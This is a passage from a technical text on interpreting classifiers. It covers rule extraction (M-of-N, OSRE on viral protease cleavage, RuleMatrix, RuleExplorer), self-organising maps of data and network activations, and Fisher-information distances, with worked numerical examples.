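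### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that long lists of conjunctions often concealed a simple count, so their method looks for the count directly. For example, a unit might have five yes-or-no inputs, a to e, with weights of 6.2, 6.1, 6.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and a threshold of 10.

1. **Group.** The program merges the closest weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {6.2, 6.1, 6.0} and {1.2, 1.0}.
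2. **Average.** Every weight becomes the mean of its group, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Drop.** Inputs d and e add at most 2.2. With one of a, b and c present, the sum is at most 8.3, and with two present it is at least 12.2. Since d and e can never decide whether the sum exceeds 10, the program removes them.
4. **Adjust.** The first three steps can change when a unit turns on, so the program retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed. This unit needs no adjustment.
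5. **Rewrite.** The condition "6.1 × number present > 10" becomes "at least 2 of a, b and c".

The rule matches the original unit on all 32 combinations of inputs. If the threshold were 8, d and e would matter, because d and e together with any one of a, b and c give at least 8.2. The exact rule would then be "at least 2 of a, b and c, or 1 of them with both d and e".

The program might still drop d and e after a second test. For each training case, it sets a group's inputs to zero, and it removes the group if this never switches the unit on or off. It therefore drops d and e if no training case combines exactly one of a, b and c with both d and e. The resulting "2 of 3" rule is right on every training case but wrong on three of the 32 possible input combinations.

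The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. The hidden unit in the pneumonia example, with activations of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.73 at different ages, breaks this assumption. If a and b are hidden units with activations of 0.7 and the other inputs are zero, rounding makes a and b "present" and the rule applies, but the actual sum is only 8.6, so the unit stays off. Towell and Shavlik reduce the problem by making the activation function steeper when they retrain the thresholds.

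They also assume that the units have meanings. Their networks start from rules written by experts, with one unit for each named concept, large weights for the conditions in the rules and small weights for everything else. Training then corrects the weights. Towell and Shavlik found that the units usually kept their meanings, but they warn that the extracted rules are hard to understand if those meanings shift a lot. The eight hidden units of the pneumonia network did not start from expert rules.

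Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. For promoters, they had 106 sequences, 53 of them promoters, and rules from the biological literature that recognised none of the promoters. The trained network had about 3,000 links, from which the method extracted nine rules. Some of these simply count matches. One, for example, requires at least three of five particular letters at fixed positions, whereas the rules from the literature required a complete match. Counting fits the chemistry, because a protein can bind to DNA when enough of several possible bonds form. Other rules are still weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The subset search, by comparison, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions.

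The promoter rules were significantly more accurate than those of four rival methods, including C4.5, and about as accurate as the network. On the second problem, finding the points where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a gene, the extracted rules did no better than C4.5. Biologists could also learn from the promoter rules' omission of the textbook conditions on the twist of the DNA helix. The network had learned to ignore these conditions, and one of the rival methods dropped them too.

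On the training sequences, the rules agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for the cutting points. But where the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for the cutting points, so they are poor evidence about its mistakes. Towell and Shavlik think the small weights held accidental patterns in the training data, so removing these weights corrected some errors. On the cutting points, the rules were more accurate than the network.

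### Why exact extraction is hard

The computation needed for the subset search grows exponentially with the number of links into a unit, while that for the M-of-N method grows roughly as the cube, not counting the retraining of thresholds. Much of the difference comes from the form of the rules. A unit with 20 equal weights can compute "at least 10 of 20", which is a single M-of-N rule. Reproducing it exactly with conjunctions requires a separate one for each choice of ten conditions, or 184,756, which takes too long even to write down.

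Extracting rules from a whole network remains difficult even with counting rules. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", all joined by "and". A network can compute this formula with one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that checks that they are all on. The rule "this network always outputs no" is then true only if no combination of inputs satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

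A program that uses only a classifier's answers cannot establish that a rule has no exceptions without testing every possible case. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are more than a billion cases, and the classifier might give an unexpected answer to just one of them. Sampling, as in TREPAN, can only show that exceptions are probably rare.

### Orthogonal search and the HIV protease

Terence Etchells and Paulo Lisboa developed a search that needs less computation, orthogonal search-based rule extraction (OSRE). It starts from a case that the classifier puts in the class of interest, changes one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and records the values for which the classification stays the same. Joining these ranges with "and" gives a candidate rule. The program repeats this from other cases, then discards duplicates and rules that add little. With eight variables of 20 values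 each, the search from one starting case tests 152 others out of 25.6 billion possible cases.

Because the search changes one variable at a time, it can miss the effect of changing two together. For example, the diagonal classifier from the previous section outputs "high" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, either variable alone can fall to 0.3 before the output changes, so the candidate rule is "if x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.3, then 'high'". But the classifier outputs "low" in 16 per cent of the area this rule covers, including at x₁ = x₂ = 0.35. Analysts therefore need to check candidate rules against other classified cases.

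In *How to find simple and accurate rules for viral protease cleavage specificities*, Rögnvaldsson, Etchells and colleagues (2009) applied OSRE to a protease, an enzyme that HIV needs to mature. Drugs that block this enzyme have been used to treat HIV for years. It cuts proteins at certain places, and whether it cuts a bond depends on the amino acids on either side.

Biologists already describe such enzymes with conjunctions of conditions. For example, the blood-clotting enzyme Factor Xa cuts after arginine if glycine comes before the arginine, aspartate or glutamate before the glycine, and one of seven listed amino acids before that. OSRE's rules take the same form, so biologists need no new notation. *Effectively predicting HIV-1 protease cleavage sites by using an ensemble learning approach* reports that, for HIV, Narayanan and colleagues found that a decision tree always did worse than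 a neural network. *Prediction of HIV-1 protease cleavage site* reports that Kim and colleagues had extracted rules from the weights of neural networks.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues used two sets of peptides, each peptide eight amino acids long. The enzyme cuts 401 of the 746 peptides in the first set and 374 of the 1,625 in the second. Each round of cross-validation gave a slightly different set of six to ten rules, so they grouped similar rules into clusters and formed consensus rules from these. They used five clusters because accuracy had stopped improving after five rules.

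In cross-validation, the full rule sets classified 87 per cent of the smaller set correctly and 93 per cent of the larger. Always predicting the more common class would have been correct for 54 and 77 per cent. The two results are not independent, because the sets share 659 peptides, seven of them with conflicting labels. A better test used 3,261 peptides that other researchers published after the team had built its rules. The paper concludes that the rules matched earlier methods in accuracy on HIV, beat them on a protease of the hepatitis C virus, and were fewer and simpler than those from earlier extraction methods.

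The hepatitis C rules gave predictions that biologists could test in the laboratory. The protease can cut itself, and Rögnvaldsson and colleagues used the rules to predict where one of these cuts occurs and to correct the reported location of another.

Fidelity here means the rules' accuracy on the peptides from which they were derived, so it measures how well the rules fit the enzyme's recorded behaviour, not how well they match a classifier.

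OSRE was also tested on artificial data for which the true rule was known. One such rule had conditions on six positions. From 100 training peptides, OSRE found only two of them, proline followed by arginine just before the cut, yet this partial rule was about 99.7 per cent accurate. If all 20 amino acids are equally common, only one random peptide in 400 has that pair, so the partial rule can misclassify very few peptides. But among peptides with the pair, the true rule allows a cut in only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 13 per cent. If a biologist designed peptides around the partial rule, most of them would not be cut. With 100,000 training peptides, OSRE still missed one of the six conditions.

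### When a stronger model's answers give better rules

An analyst can learn rules directly from recorded outcomes or train a stronger model first and use its predictions to help learn them. In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) tested when the second approach helps. They trained a random forest or a set of boosted trees (trees grown in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones) on 100 or 400 cases. They used this model to label many artificial cases, then learned a small tree or rule list from the real and artificial cases together. They repeated this on 30 datasets, splitting each into training and test cases in 25 different ways.

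With small models, most established methods of creating artificial cases did not improve accuracy on average. TREPAN's method, which draws each variable separately, tended to do worse than using no artificial cases when there were 400 real ones. The four methods that helped all place new cases close to real ones, as Zhou and colleagues did. One, kernel density estimation, spreads a small bell curve around each real case in all variables at once. Another, SMOTE, creates cases between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours.

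The indirect method with kernel density estimation closed 20 to 60 per cent of the accuracy gap between an ordinary tree and the stronger model, though it did not help every time. The table gives the results with a random forest and 400 training cases. IREP and RIPPER are programs that learn ordered lists of rules, limited here to at most eight rules per list.

| Model learned | Detour more accurate | Equal | Detour less accurate |
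|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with tuned size | 479 | 64 | 207 |
| IREP | 535 | 0 | 215 |
| RIPPER | 490 | 2 | 258 |

So an analyst who used the detour with RIPPER would have got a worse list about a third of the time. Rule size also matters when judging claims of improvement. When Arzamasov and colleagues let trees grow large, almost every way of creating cases seemed to help, partly because a large tree learned from few cases is easy to improve on. Four of five earlier papers that reported better accuracy had not limited rule size.

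Real cases without recorded outcomes, once labelled by the stronger model, tended to give more accurate rules than cases generated by kernel density estimation, even though there were fewer real cases. A hospital with old records that lack outcomes should therefore use those before generating artificial patient records.

The four successful methods also raised the fidelity of small trees, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found that their surrogates agreed with a forest no more often than ordinary trees did. The small training sets in the 2021 study probably explain part of the difference, because an ordinary tree grown on 100 cases leaves more room for improvement.

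### Keeping the list short: RuleMatrix and RuleExplorer

RuleMatrix also learns from a classifier's predictions. To create artificial cases, it draws combinations of categorical values as often as they occur in the training data, then takes numerical values from bell curves around the real cases that share each combination. It uses only combinations found in the data, so unlike TREPAN, it cannot create a pregnant man. The classifier labels the artificial cases, and a rule learner selects an ordered list from a pool of candidate rules. The learner's settings favour short lists with few conditions per rule.

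Using more artificial cases raises fidelity but makes the list of rules much longer. Ming and colleagues recommend starting with as many artificial cases as real ones, and adding more until fidelity is good or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. On seven datasets, with neural networks and support vector machines (another type of classifier that is hard to read), average fidelity ranged from 86.8 to 97.9 per cent. The lowest figure came from the deepest network, on a problem with four classes.

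Two filters then shorten the display, one by collapsing rules that apply to few cases and the other by collapsing rules that do not separate the classes clearly. The user can expand the collapsed rules. For a diabetes network, Ming and colleagues extracted 22 rules with a fidelity of 91 per cent and collapsed those that covered less than 2 per cent of the data, or about 11 of the 576 training patients. A clinician who leaves the filters on could miss the rules for rare patients and for those whose class is doubtful.

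The diabetes list also shows how easily the order of the rules can mislead readers. Rule 1 predicts diabetes when plasma glucose is above 176. Rules 2 to 5 all predict no diabetes, and Ming and colleagues conclude from them that patients under 32 with a body mass index below 36.5 are unlikely to have the disease. The list supports this only for patients whose glucose is 176 or lower, because rule 1 has already classified the others as diabetic.

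*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the rules already in a tree ensemble, such as a random forest. The twelve test models each contained between 2,126 and 52,455 rules. The program selects 80 to show at first. Ordinary selection favours rules that cover many cases, but Li and colleagues also wanted to include unusual rules, because these can reveal flaws in the model, such as approving a credit card because the applicant has a driving licence.

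To find unusual rules, the program fits a logistic regression that predicts a rule's answer from its conditions. If the regression gives the rule's actual answer a probability of 0.1, the rule's anomaly score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The program then looks for the set of at most 80 rules that minimises

(total loss over the cases) − λ × (total anomaly score of the chosen rules).

The loss for a case is zero if the chosen rules favour the ensemble's answer over every other class by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. With a margin of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the loss is 0.2. The number λ sets the weight given to unusual rules, and Li and colleagues keep it low enough that fidelity falls by no more than 1 per cent.

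Choosing the best 80 rules is NP-hard, so the program first lets each rule be partly chosen, which makes the problem much easier, and then rounds each choice to in or out. The resulting set may not be the best possible one. The calculation took about a minute for a credit card model and three to four hours for a share price model with 81,000 rules.

RuleExplorer's fidelity on test cases ranged from 83.5 to 97.4 per cent. RuleMatrix, limited to 80 rules, ranged from 77.2 to 97.0 per cent on the same models. It came within two percentage points of RuleExplorer on eight of the twelve models, but was about seven to eleven points lower on three models that had four or seven classes.

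RuleExplorer hides most of a forest's rules at first. For the credit card forest, the first screen shows about 1 per cent of 7,085 rules. The tool assigns each hidden rule to the most similar visible one, and users can zoom in on a rule to see more of its neighbours. Each visible rule is only one vote in the original forest, so other rules may outvote even an alarming one for every applicant it covers.

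The anomaly score compares a rule with the model's other rules, not with what experts know. In a forest trained on the pneumonia data, most rules that mention asthma might well predict low risk. The logistic regression would learn this pattern, so a rule that links asthma to low risk would get a low anomaly score. The score is therefore better suited to finding rules that conflict with the rest of the model than to finding errors that most of the rules share.

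### Rules for transformers

The classifiers described so far take a fixed set of variables, but a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes text of varying length. Its attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, in proportions that depend on the text.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes a first attempt to express attention layers as rules. It defines some forms of rule, extracts them from a trained language model and measures how well they approximate individual features. A feature here is a pattern of activation that may stand for a single concept (a later section covers sparse autoencoders, which search for such patterns). Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but others were hard to describe concisely. The paper leaves further types of rule,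 better features and larger parts of the model to future work.

A rule for one attention feature describes an intermediate step, much like Towell and Shavlik's rule for one hidden unit. To explain an answer, someone would have to chain such rules through all the later layers, and the approximation errors could add up. Towell and Shavlik could begin with concepts that biologists had named, whereas researchers studying a language model must first work out what each feature stands for.

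## Self-organising maps of the data and of a classifier's outputs

Each unit on the grid of a self-organising map has a prototype, a point in the data space that represents a group of cases, and neighbouring units have similar prototypes. A doctor can use the map to view thousands of patients, each with dozens of measurements, in one picture. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in the early 1980s, and *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) put the number of publications on it at more than 10,000.

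### Fitting the map

The program takes one case x at a time and finds the winner, the unit whose prototype is closest to x. It then moves the prototype mᵢ of every unit i towards x:

mᵢ(t + 1) = mᵢ(t) + hᵢ(t) × [x(t) − mᵢ(t)],

where t counts the steps and hᵢ, the neighbourhood function, sets how far unit i moves. A common choice is

hᵢ = α × e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the distance on the grid between unit i and the winner, α is the learning rate and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The program picks the winner by distance in the data but moves the other units according to their distance on the grid, and so units that are close on the grid end up with similar prototypes.

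In this example, the map is a row of three units, A, B and C, and each patient has two values, age and breathing rate, both scaled from 0 to 1. One patient has the values (0.8, 0.8), α is 0.5 and σ is 1.

| Unit | Prototype before | Distance to the patient | Steps from the winner | h | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.78 | 2 | 0.07 | (0.24, 0.33) |
| B | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | (0.59, 0.52) |
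| C | (0.90, 0.60) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 | (0.85, 0.70) |

C wins and moves halfway to the patient. B covers 30 per cent of its distance and A only 7 per cent.

The program repeats this for many cases while α and σ shrink. Kohonen advises starting σ at about half the diameter of the grid and reducing it over roughly 1,000 steps. σ should stay above about half the spacing between units, because without a neighbourhood the map loses its order. For practical work he recommends only the batch version, which assigns every case to its winner and then replaces each prototype with a weighted mean of the cases. Cases assigned to nearby units get the most weight. This version needs no learning rate, and the prototypes usually settle after a few to a few dozen rounds.

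The result depends on the scales of the variables. If the table gave age in days, age would determine almost every winner, so analysts usually rescale the variables first.

### Reading the map

The U-matrix colours each unit by the average distance between its prototype and those of its neighbours. In the row above, the values after the update are 0.40 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.31 for C. On a larger map, high values form ridges between groups of similar units.

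A component plane is a copy of the grid coloured by the prototypes' values for one variable. The values from left to right are 0.24, 0.59 and 0.85 for age, and 0.33, 0.52 and 0.70 for breathing rate. Both rise, so on this tiny map older patients also breathe faster.

A third display shows the number of cases on each unit. *An Intelligent System-on-a-Chip for a Real-Time Assessment of Fuel Consumption* (2025), which groups driving data on an 11 by 11 grid of units, notes that units with few cases help locate the borders between clusters. As a rough guide, Kohonen says such counts need about 50 cases per unit on average. When the cases have recorded classes, he labels each unit with the majority class among its cases.

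Software now produces these pictures routinely. *torchsom* (2025) presents a library that draws all of them, along with a map of how reliable each unit is. In *An advanced visualization of self-organizing maps by determining data clusters*, Stefanovič and Kurasova (2025) propose another display, meant to make clusters easier to identify.

### Maps within maps

An ordinary map has a fixed size and shows every part of the data at the same level of detail. The growing hierarchical version starts with a small map, often two units by two. It adds rows or columns where the prototypes fit their cases worst, until the average error falls below a set fraction of the error one level up. If the cases on a unit still differ too much, that unit gets its own map.

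Martínez-Martínez, Escandell-Montero and colleagues draw each of these small maps as a pie chart in *Growing Hierarchical Sectors on Sectors* (2011). The chart is an earlier form of their display for classification trees. Each sector represents a unit instead of a class, and its bands again represent the variables. When a unit has its own map, a new pie chart branches off from its sector.

They tried the display on the 572 Italian olive oils that they later used for trees. The first chart has four sectors: Sardinia with 117 oils, the North with 132, South Apulia with 215, and the rest of the South with 108. Every sector except South Apulia has a second chart. The one for Sardinia has three Sardinian sectors and a fourth, with 19 oils, labelled East Liguria, which is in the North. The first chart does not show these oils because each label names only the most common region. Similarly, the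 unit labelled Sicily holds 23 oils, some from North Apulia, although the data contain 36 Sicilian oils.

Band width can also be misleading, since it shows how large a variable's value is relative to the others in the same sector. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues treat narrow bands as a sign of low relevance, but the eighth fatty acid, one of the two that best separate the regions in the first chart, has bands so narrow in some sectors that the figure needs a magnified inset.

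### Rules from regions

An analyst can turn a map into rules by grouping neighbouring units into a region, finding the variables whose values differ between that region and the rest of the map, and writing the differences as conditions. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the first olive oil chart to read off the rule that an oil with a high value of the eighth acid comes from the South and one with a low value comes from the North or Sardinia.

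"High" has no fixed threshold here, and its meaning changes between charts because each has its own colour scale. In the first chart, the Sardinian oils are low in the eighth acid. In the chart below it, the Sardinian sectors are high and the East Ligurian sector is low. An expert who applied the first rule to the second chart would assign the Sardinian oils to the South.

The map can supply a threshold, because the boundary between two units lies halfway between their prototypes. For age alone, the boundary between units B and C is (0.59 + 0.85)/2 = 0.72. Suppose a classifier predicts low risk at B's prototype and high risk at C's. The rule for unit C is then "if scaled age is above 0.72, high risk". But a classifier that switches from low to high risk at 0.65 or 0.80 would produce the same labels and the same rule. The rule gives the map boundary, and the classifier's decision boundary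 could be anywhere between the two prototypes. To find it, the analyst has to query the classifier at points between them.

### What a map of the cases leaves out

A map fitted only to patients' measurements can show a hospital which patients form groups, which are unusual, and which kinds are so rare that any classifier would have had few examples to learn from. But, as the first section explained, the map would look the same whichever classifier the hospital used.

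Adding the recorded classes doesn't change this. *TabSOM* (2026) uses a map to turn tables into images, and also ranks variables by how well they separate two classes. For each class, it averages a variable's component plane over the map, weighting each unit by the share of that class's cases that fall on it. The variable's importance is the absolute difference between the two averages.

Suppose that of the patients who died, 10 per cent are on unit A, 30 per cent on B and 60 per cent on C, while for survivors the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The average for age is 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.59 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.71 for those who died and 0.47 for survivors. The difference, 0.24, is the importance of age. The calculation uses the patients' actual outcomes and none of the classifier's predictions, so the ranking would be the same even if the classifier ignored age.

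### Marking a classifier on the map

The simplest way to bring in the classifier is to run it on the cases and colour each unit by the average class probability of the cases assigned to it. The layout still comes from the data, while the colours show the classifier's outputs. The analyst can also use the map as a surrogate by predicting that a new case will get the class the classifier gave most often to cases on the same unit. The analyst can then measure the map's fidelity in the same way as a tree's.

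In an early study, *Visualization of Support Vector Machines with Unsupervised Learning*, Hamel (2006) displayed support vector machines on maps of medical data. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The training cases that determine this boundary are called support vectors, and they include any cases the classifier has to treat as exceptions. Hamel fitted each map to the measurements alone, labelled the units with the classes of their cases and marked each support vector with an asterisk. He then drew the decision boundary by hand, using the support vectors as a guide. The shading of the units shows how well the prototypes fit their cases and does not depend on the classifier.

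The largest dataset used 30 variables to describe cells from 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant. Malignant cases filled the right of the map and benign ones the left, with most support vectors along the border. Hamel took the smooth border as a sign that far fewer variables would be enough. The classifier's weights suggested that about four were needed, and reducing the number of variables did not change the map much.

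The second dataset had 38 bone marrow samples from two types of leukaemia, with 7,129 measurements of gene activity each. The border on the map was again smooth, but some support vectors, the samples that help to determine the boundary in the full space, lay very far from it, deep inside one class's region. Hamel then trained a new classifier on only the five highest-ranked genes. It had fewer support vectors, and most lay near the border. The second map is easier to read, but it shows the new classifier and doesn't explain the original one.

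The third dataset consisted of infrared measurements of 52 cervical cell samples, nine of them precancerous. For this dataset, the boundary was split into two pieces, and two support vectors of opposite classes were assigned to the same unit.

These datasets are small for the method. By Kohonen's guideline of 50 cases per unit, the breast cancer data would support a map of about 11 units, and the other two datasets would support a single unit each. Hamel wanted to place individual cases more than to count them, so the guideline doesn't rule out his maps. But a border based on 38 samples could easily move if a few more were added.

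### A boundary inside a unit

If the classifier assigns two cases on the same unit to different classes, its decision boundary passes between them, and a map with one colour per unit cannot show the boundary there. The two support vectors that share a unit in the cervical data raise this problem.

For example, suppose a unit holds two patients, one aged 78 who takes 46 breaths a minute and one aged 76 who takes 40. The logistic regression for pneumonia in the first section gives the first patient a probability of death of 0.57 and the second 0.39, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it predicts death only for the first. The prototype midway between them has a probability of 0.48, so an analyst who ran the classifier on the prototype alone would colour the whole unit "survives".

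It is safer to colour units by the answers for the actual cases and to mark units with mixed answers. *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* (2026) describes a classifier for astronomical data that works with such mixtures. For each unit, the classifier counts the labelled cases in each class, adds counts from nearby units until there are enough cases, and converts the totals to probabilities. It assigns the leading class only if that class has a large enough share and a large enough lead over the next, and otherwise abstains.

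That method uses recorded classes, but an analyst could apply the same test to a classifier's predictions. If a unit had nine predictions of "survives" and three of "dies", adding one to each count to allow for the small sample would give "survives" a share of (9 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 0.71. If the required share were 0.8, the unit would stay blank. The blank units would then show roughly where the classifier's boundary lies. Finer grids narrow this blank band, and so might a map fitted with a distance derived from the classifier, which the next section describes.

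### Mapping a network's activations

An analyst can also run the cases through a neural network and fit the map to the activations of one layer. Two patients then lie close together if the network represents them similarly, even if their measurements differ, so the map depends on which network is used.

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, did this for a network that read short biographies of painters and predicted whether a major museum held their work. The data covered about 23,800 painters, of whom 2,416 had work in such a museum. After balancing the two classes, the network was right on 72.6 per cent of test cases. d'Aquin fitted a map of 15 by 15 units to each of its three layers and recorded how often each unit won. He then did the same for groups such as French painters, which the network had never received as labels.

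To compare a group with the whole dataset, he used relative entropy,

D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the share of the group on unit i and Qᵢ is the share of all cases there. If a map had two units, with all cases divided evenly between them and the group divided 80 to 20, D would be 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. It is zero when the group is spread like everyone else.

d'Aquin chose this measure from four by assuming that the two classes the network predicts should stand out more in layers closer to the output. Relative entropy rose towards the output for both classes, from 0.039 at its lowest to 0.52. The other three measures behaved very differently for the two classes.

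Painters from Florence stood out in the last layer, and painters from Antwerp and New York in the first. D'Aquin suggests that biographies of the Antwerp and New York painters use distinctive words that have little effect on the prediction, whereas the Florence group may reflect a rule or a bias in the network. Many of the groups that stood out, such as American women painters, were defined by place or personal attributes rather than by the kind of work they produced.

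A second network estimated people's ages from photographs, with an average error of 6.44 years. Ethnic groups had higher relative entropy on average than the two genders. D'Aquin reads this as a sign that ethnicity influences the model more than gender does, but adds that the cause may instead be age differences between the ethnic groups in the dataset.

The same caution applies to Florence. The last layer largely separates the biographies into the two predicted classes, so any group that mostly gets the same prediction will gather in one part of the map, whether or not the network has learned anything about Florence. Replacing the city's name in the biographies and checking whether the predictions change would test this directly.

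Relative entropy also depends on group size. The data include 151 French painters. If all cases used the 225 units equally, a random group of that size would have a relative entropy of about 0.8, and a random group of 30, the size of the smallest category in the study, would have about 2.1. Ranking groups by relative entropy therefore partly ranks them by size. Comparing one group across layers avoids most of this problem, and comparing each group with random groups of the same size would address it more fully.

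In some recent models the map is part of the network, so it needs no separate fitting to the model's activations. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (2025) reviews several, including one by Manduchi and colleagues that sorts patients' vital signs and laboratory results into states on a map, so that a clinician can follow a patient from one state to the next. But these models group cases without predicting a given class, so they don't help a hospital understand a classifier it already has.

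### Unequal magnification

Areas on a self-organising map are not proportional to numbers of cases. In theory, for a single variable and a row of many units, with a neighbourhood that spans many of them, the density of prototypes is proportional to the two-thirds power of the density of the data. Where the data are eight times as dense, the prototypes are therefore only 8^(2/3) = 4 times as dense.

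Suppose two age ranges of equal width contain 800 and 100 patients. Under the law, 40 of the map's 50 units go to the first range and ten to the second. The smaller group makes up 11 per cent of the patients but takes up 20 per cent of the map, because each of its units represents ten patients, while each unit in the larger group represents 20. For two-dimensional grids the law is only a rough guide. Showing the number of cases on each unit lets readers see how common a group is, which its area on the map can misrepresent.

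The map also distorts distances, since few units lie in the empty space between clusters. To address this, Tosi and Vellido (2012), in *Cartogram representation of the batch-SOM magnification factor*, use a cartogram, a type of geographical map that enlarges or shrinks regions according to some quantity, such as population. They calculate how much of the data space each small patch of the grid covers, then stretch or compress the patches in proportion.

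They tested the method on 1,500 artificial points in three round, widely separated clusters in three dimensions, using a map of 20 by 20 units. The plain map showed only narrow gaps between the clusters, and the cartogram widened them enough to make the separation clear. However, some points in the stretched areas belonged to the outer parts of the clusters, and Tosi and Vellido warn against assuming that such areas are empty. In a medical map, these points could be the unusual patients a doctor most wants to find, so the cartogram should be shown with the counts beside it. Stretching the map by its U-matrix also widened the gaps. They call their assessment preliminary, and they did not test whether experts read the redrawn map more accurately.

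### Torn neighbourhoods and different starts

Self-organising maps cannot always preserve the topography of the data, although *parHSOM* (2026), which presents a parallel version of the hierarchical map, states that they reduce the number of dimensions "without loss of topographical information". Suppose the only variable is the time of admission, recorded as a position on a 24-hour clock face, and the map is a row of 12 units with prototypes two hours apart. Because the row has two ends, the map must break the ring of the clock somewhere. If the break is at midnight, patients admitted at 23:30 and 00:30 lie at opposite ends of the map. A map with a different start might break the ring at noon instead.

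Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, found such tears when they arranged the 128 hidden units of a digit-recognition network to place units with similar activity close together. They compared 11 layout methods, and only the self-organising map split groups of similar units into several regions. They explain that the method does not penalise similarity between distant places on the grid. They preferred layouts from a different projection method, followed by a step that spread the points out evenly.

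Two measures help to detect a poor map. Quantisation error is the average distance between a case and its winner's prototype. In the worked update, this distance fell from 0.22 to 0.11 for the one patient shown. Topographic error is the share of cases whose closest and second-closest units are not neighbours on the grid. On the clock map, these are the patients admitted between 23:00 and 01:00, or about 8 per cent of the total if admissions are spread evenly over the day.

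Reducing one error can increase the other. A narrow neighbourhood lets the prototypes follow the cases closely, which lowers quantisation error, but the grid may fold and raise topographic error. Adding units also lowers quantisation error, even if the map is no better, so comparisons of it are fair only between maps of the same size. Topographic error depends only on the two units closest to each case, so it can miss a tear that runs through a sparsely populated region. Neither measure uses the classifier's outputs, so a map could do well on both and still have low fidelity.

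The starting prototypes also affect the result. Kohonen notes that they can be random, but recommends spacing them regularly along the two directions in which the data vary most, because the map then settles much faster. Fort, Letremy and Cottrell (2002), in *Advantages and drawbacks of the Batch Kohonen algorithm*, point out that the original algorithm involves chance, whereas the batch version is deterministic. A batch map with a regular start will therefore come out the same every time, though a map of the clock would still have a break, always in the same place.

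Fitting several maps from random starts shows which features of a map depend on the start. Counting how often two cases land on the same unit or on adjacent ones is better than comparing their positions, because a map and its mirror image contain the same information. On a grid of ten by ten units, a unit and its immediate neighbours make up at most nine of the 100 units, so two unrelated cases would be this close in roughly 9 per cent of maps if cases were spread evenly. A pair that is close in 95 maps out of 100 reflects something in the data, while a pair that is close in only 15 may be close on the doctor's map because of the random start. A cartogram cannot show this, because it stretches a single map and leaves each unit's neighbours unchanged.

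## Distances that measure what the classifier responds to

A self-organising map usually picks the winning unit by straight-line distance, which counts every variable equally. Suppose a table has 100 variables on the same scale, and a classifier uses only one of them, age. Two patients who differ by 0.5 on every variable are 5 apart. If they were the same age, they would still be 4.97 apart. So a map of these patients would hardly reflect age, the only variable that changes the classifier's answer.

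Giving each variable a fixed weight in a distance fails when a variable matters only for some cases. For example, a neural network's predicted risk might rise steeply with breathing rate in patients over 70 but not change with it in younger ones. The Fisher information metric accounts for this difference by measuring how much the class probabilities change between cases.

### From probabilities to distances

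For each class c, let g_c be the gradient of log p(c|x), the list of rates at which it changes with each variable. The Fisher information matrix at x is

F(x) = Σ_c p(c|x) g_c g_cᵀ.

It has one row and one column per variable. Each entry multiplies the rates for two variables and averages the product over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The length d of a small step dx is given by

d² = dxᵀ F(x) dx = Σ_c (dp_c)² / p(c|x),

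where dp_c is the change in the probability of class c. With two classes, a step from 50 to 51 per cent has length 0.02. A step from 1 to 2 per cent, which doubles the risk, has length 0.083. That suits the pneumonia problem, where risks of 1 to 5 per cent mattered most.

The distance between two cases further apart is the length of the shortest path between them, found by adding up small steps:

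D(x, x′) = minimum over paths of ∫ √(dxᵀ F dx).

Logistic regression gives a simple answer. A small change dz in its score z changes the probability p by p(1 − p) dz, and the step has length dp/√(p(1 − p)). Adding up these steps gives

D = 2 |arcsin √p₂ − arcsin √p₁|.

| From p | To p | Change in score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.018 | 0.142 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
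| 0 | 1 | unlimited | 3.14 |

The first two rows have equal steps in the score, but the second step is much shorter because it hardly changes the probability. The third row compares the two pneumonia patients from the first section, aged 50 and 70.

A 90-year-old patient who takes 20 breaths a minute and a 30-year-old who takes 56 both get a score of −1.6 and a predicted risk of 17 per cent from this classifier. The distance between them is therefore zero, even though a doctor would see two very different patients.

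Ruiz, Jarman and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in *The role of Fisher information in primary data space for neighbourhood mapping* and state that the length doesn't depend on the path. This holds only if the score never reverses direction along the path. A path on which the score goes from 0.5 to 0.99 and back to 0.5 has length 2.74.

### Finding the shortest path

No such formula covers neural networks in general, so programs approximate the shortest path. The simplest method cuts the straight line between two cases into short pieces and adds up their lengths. Another lets the path pass through other cases, which often gives a shorter path. Ruiz and colleagues propose a third, which places points along the straight line and shifts them sideways to shorten the path.

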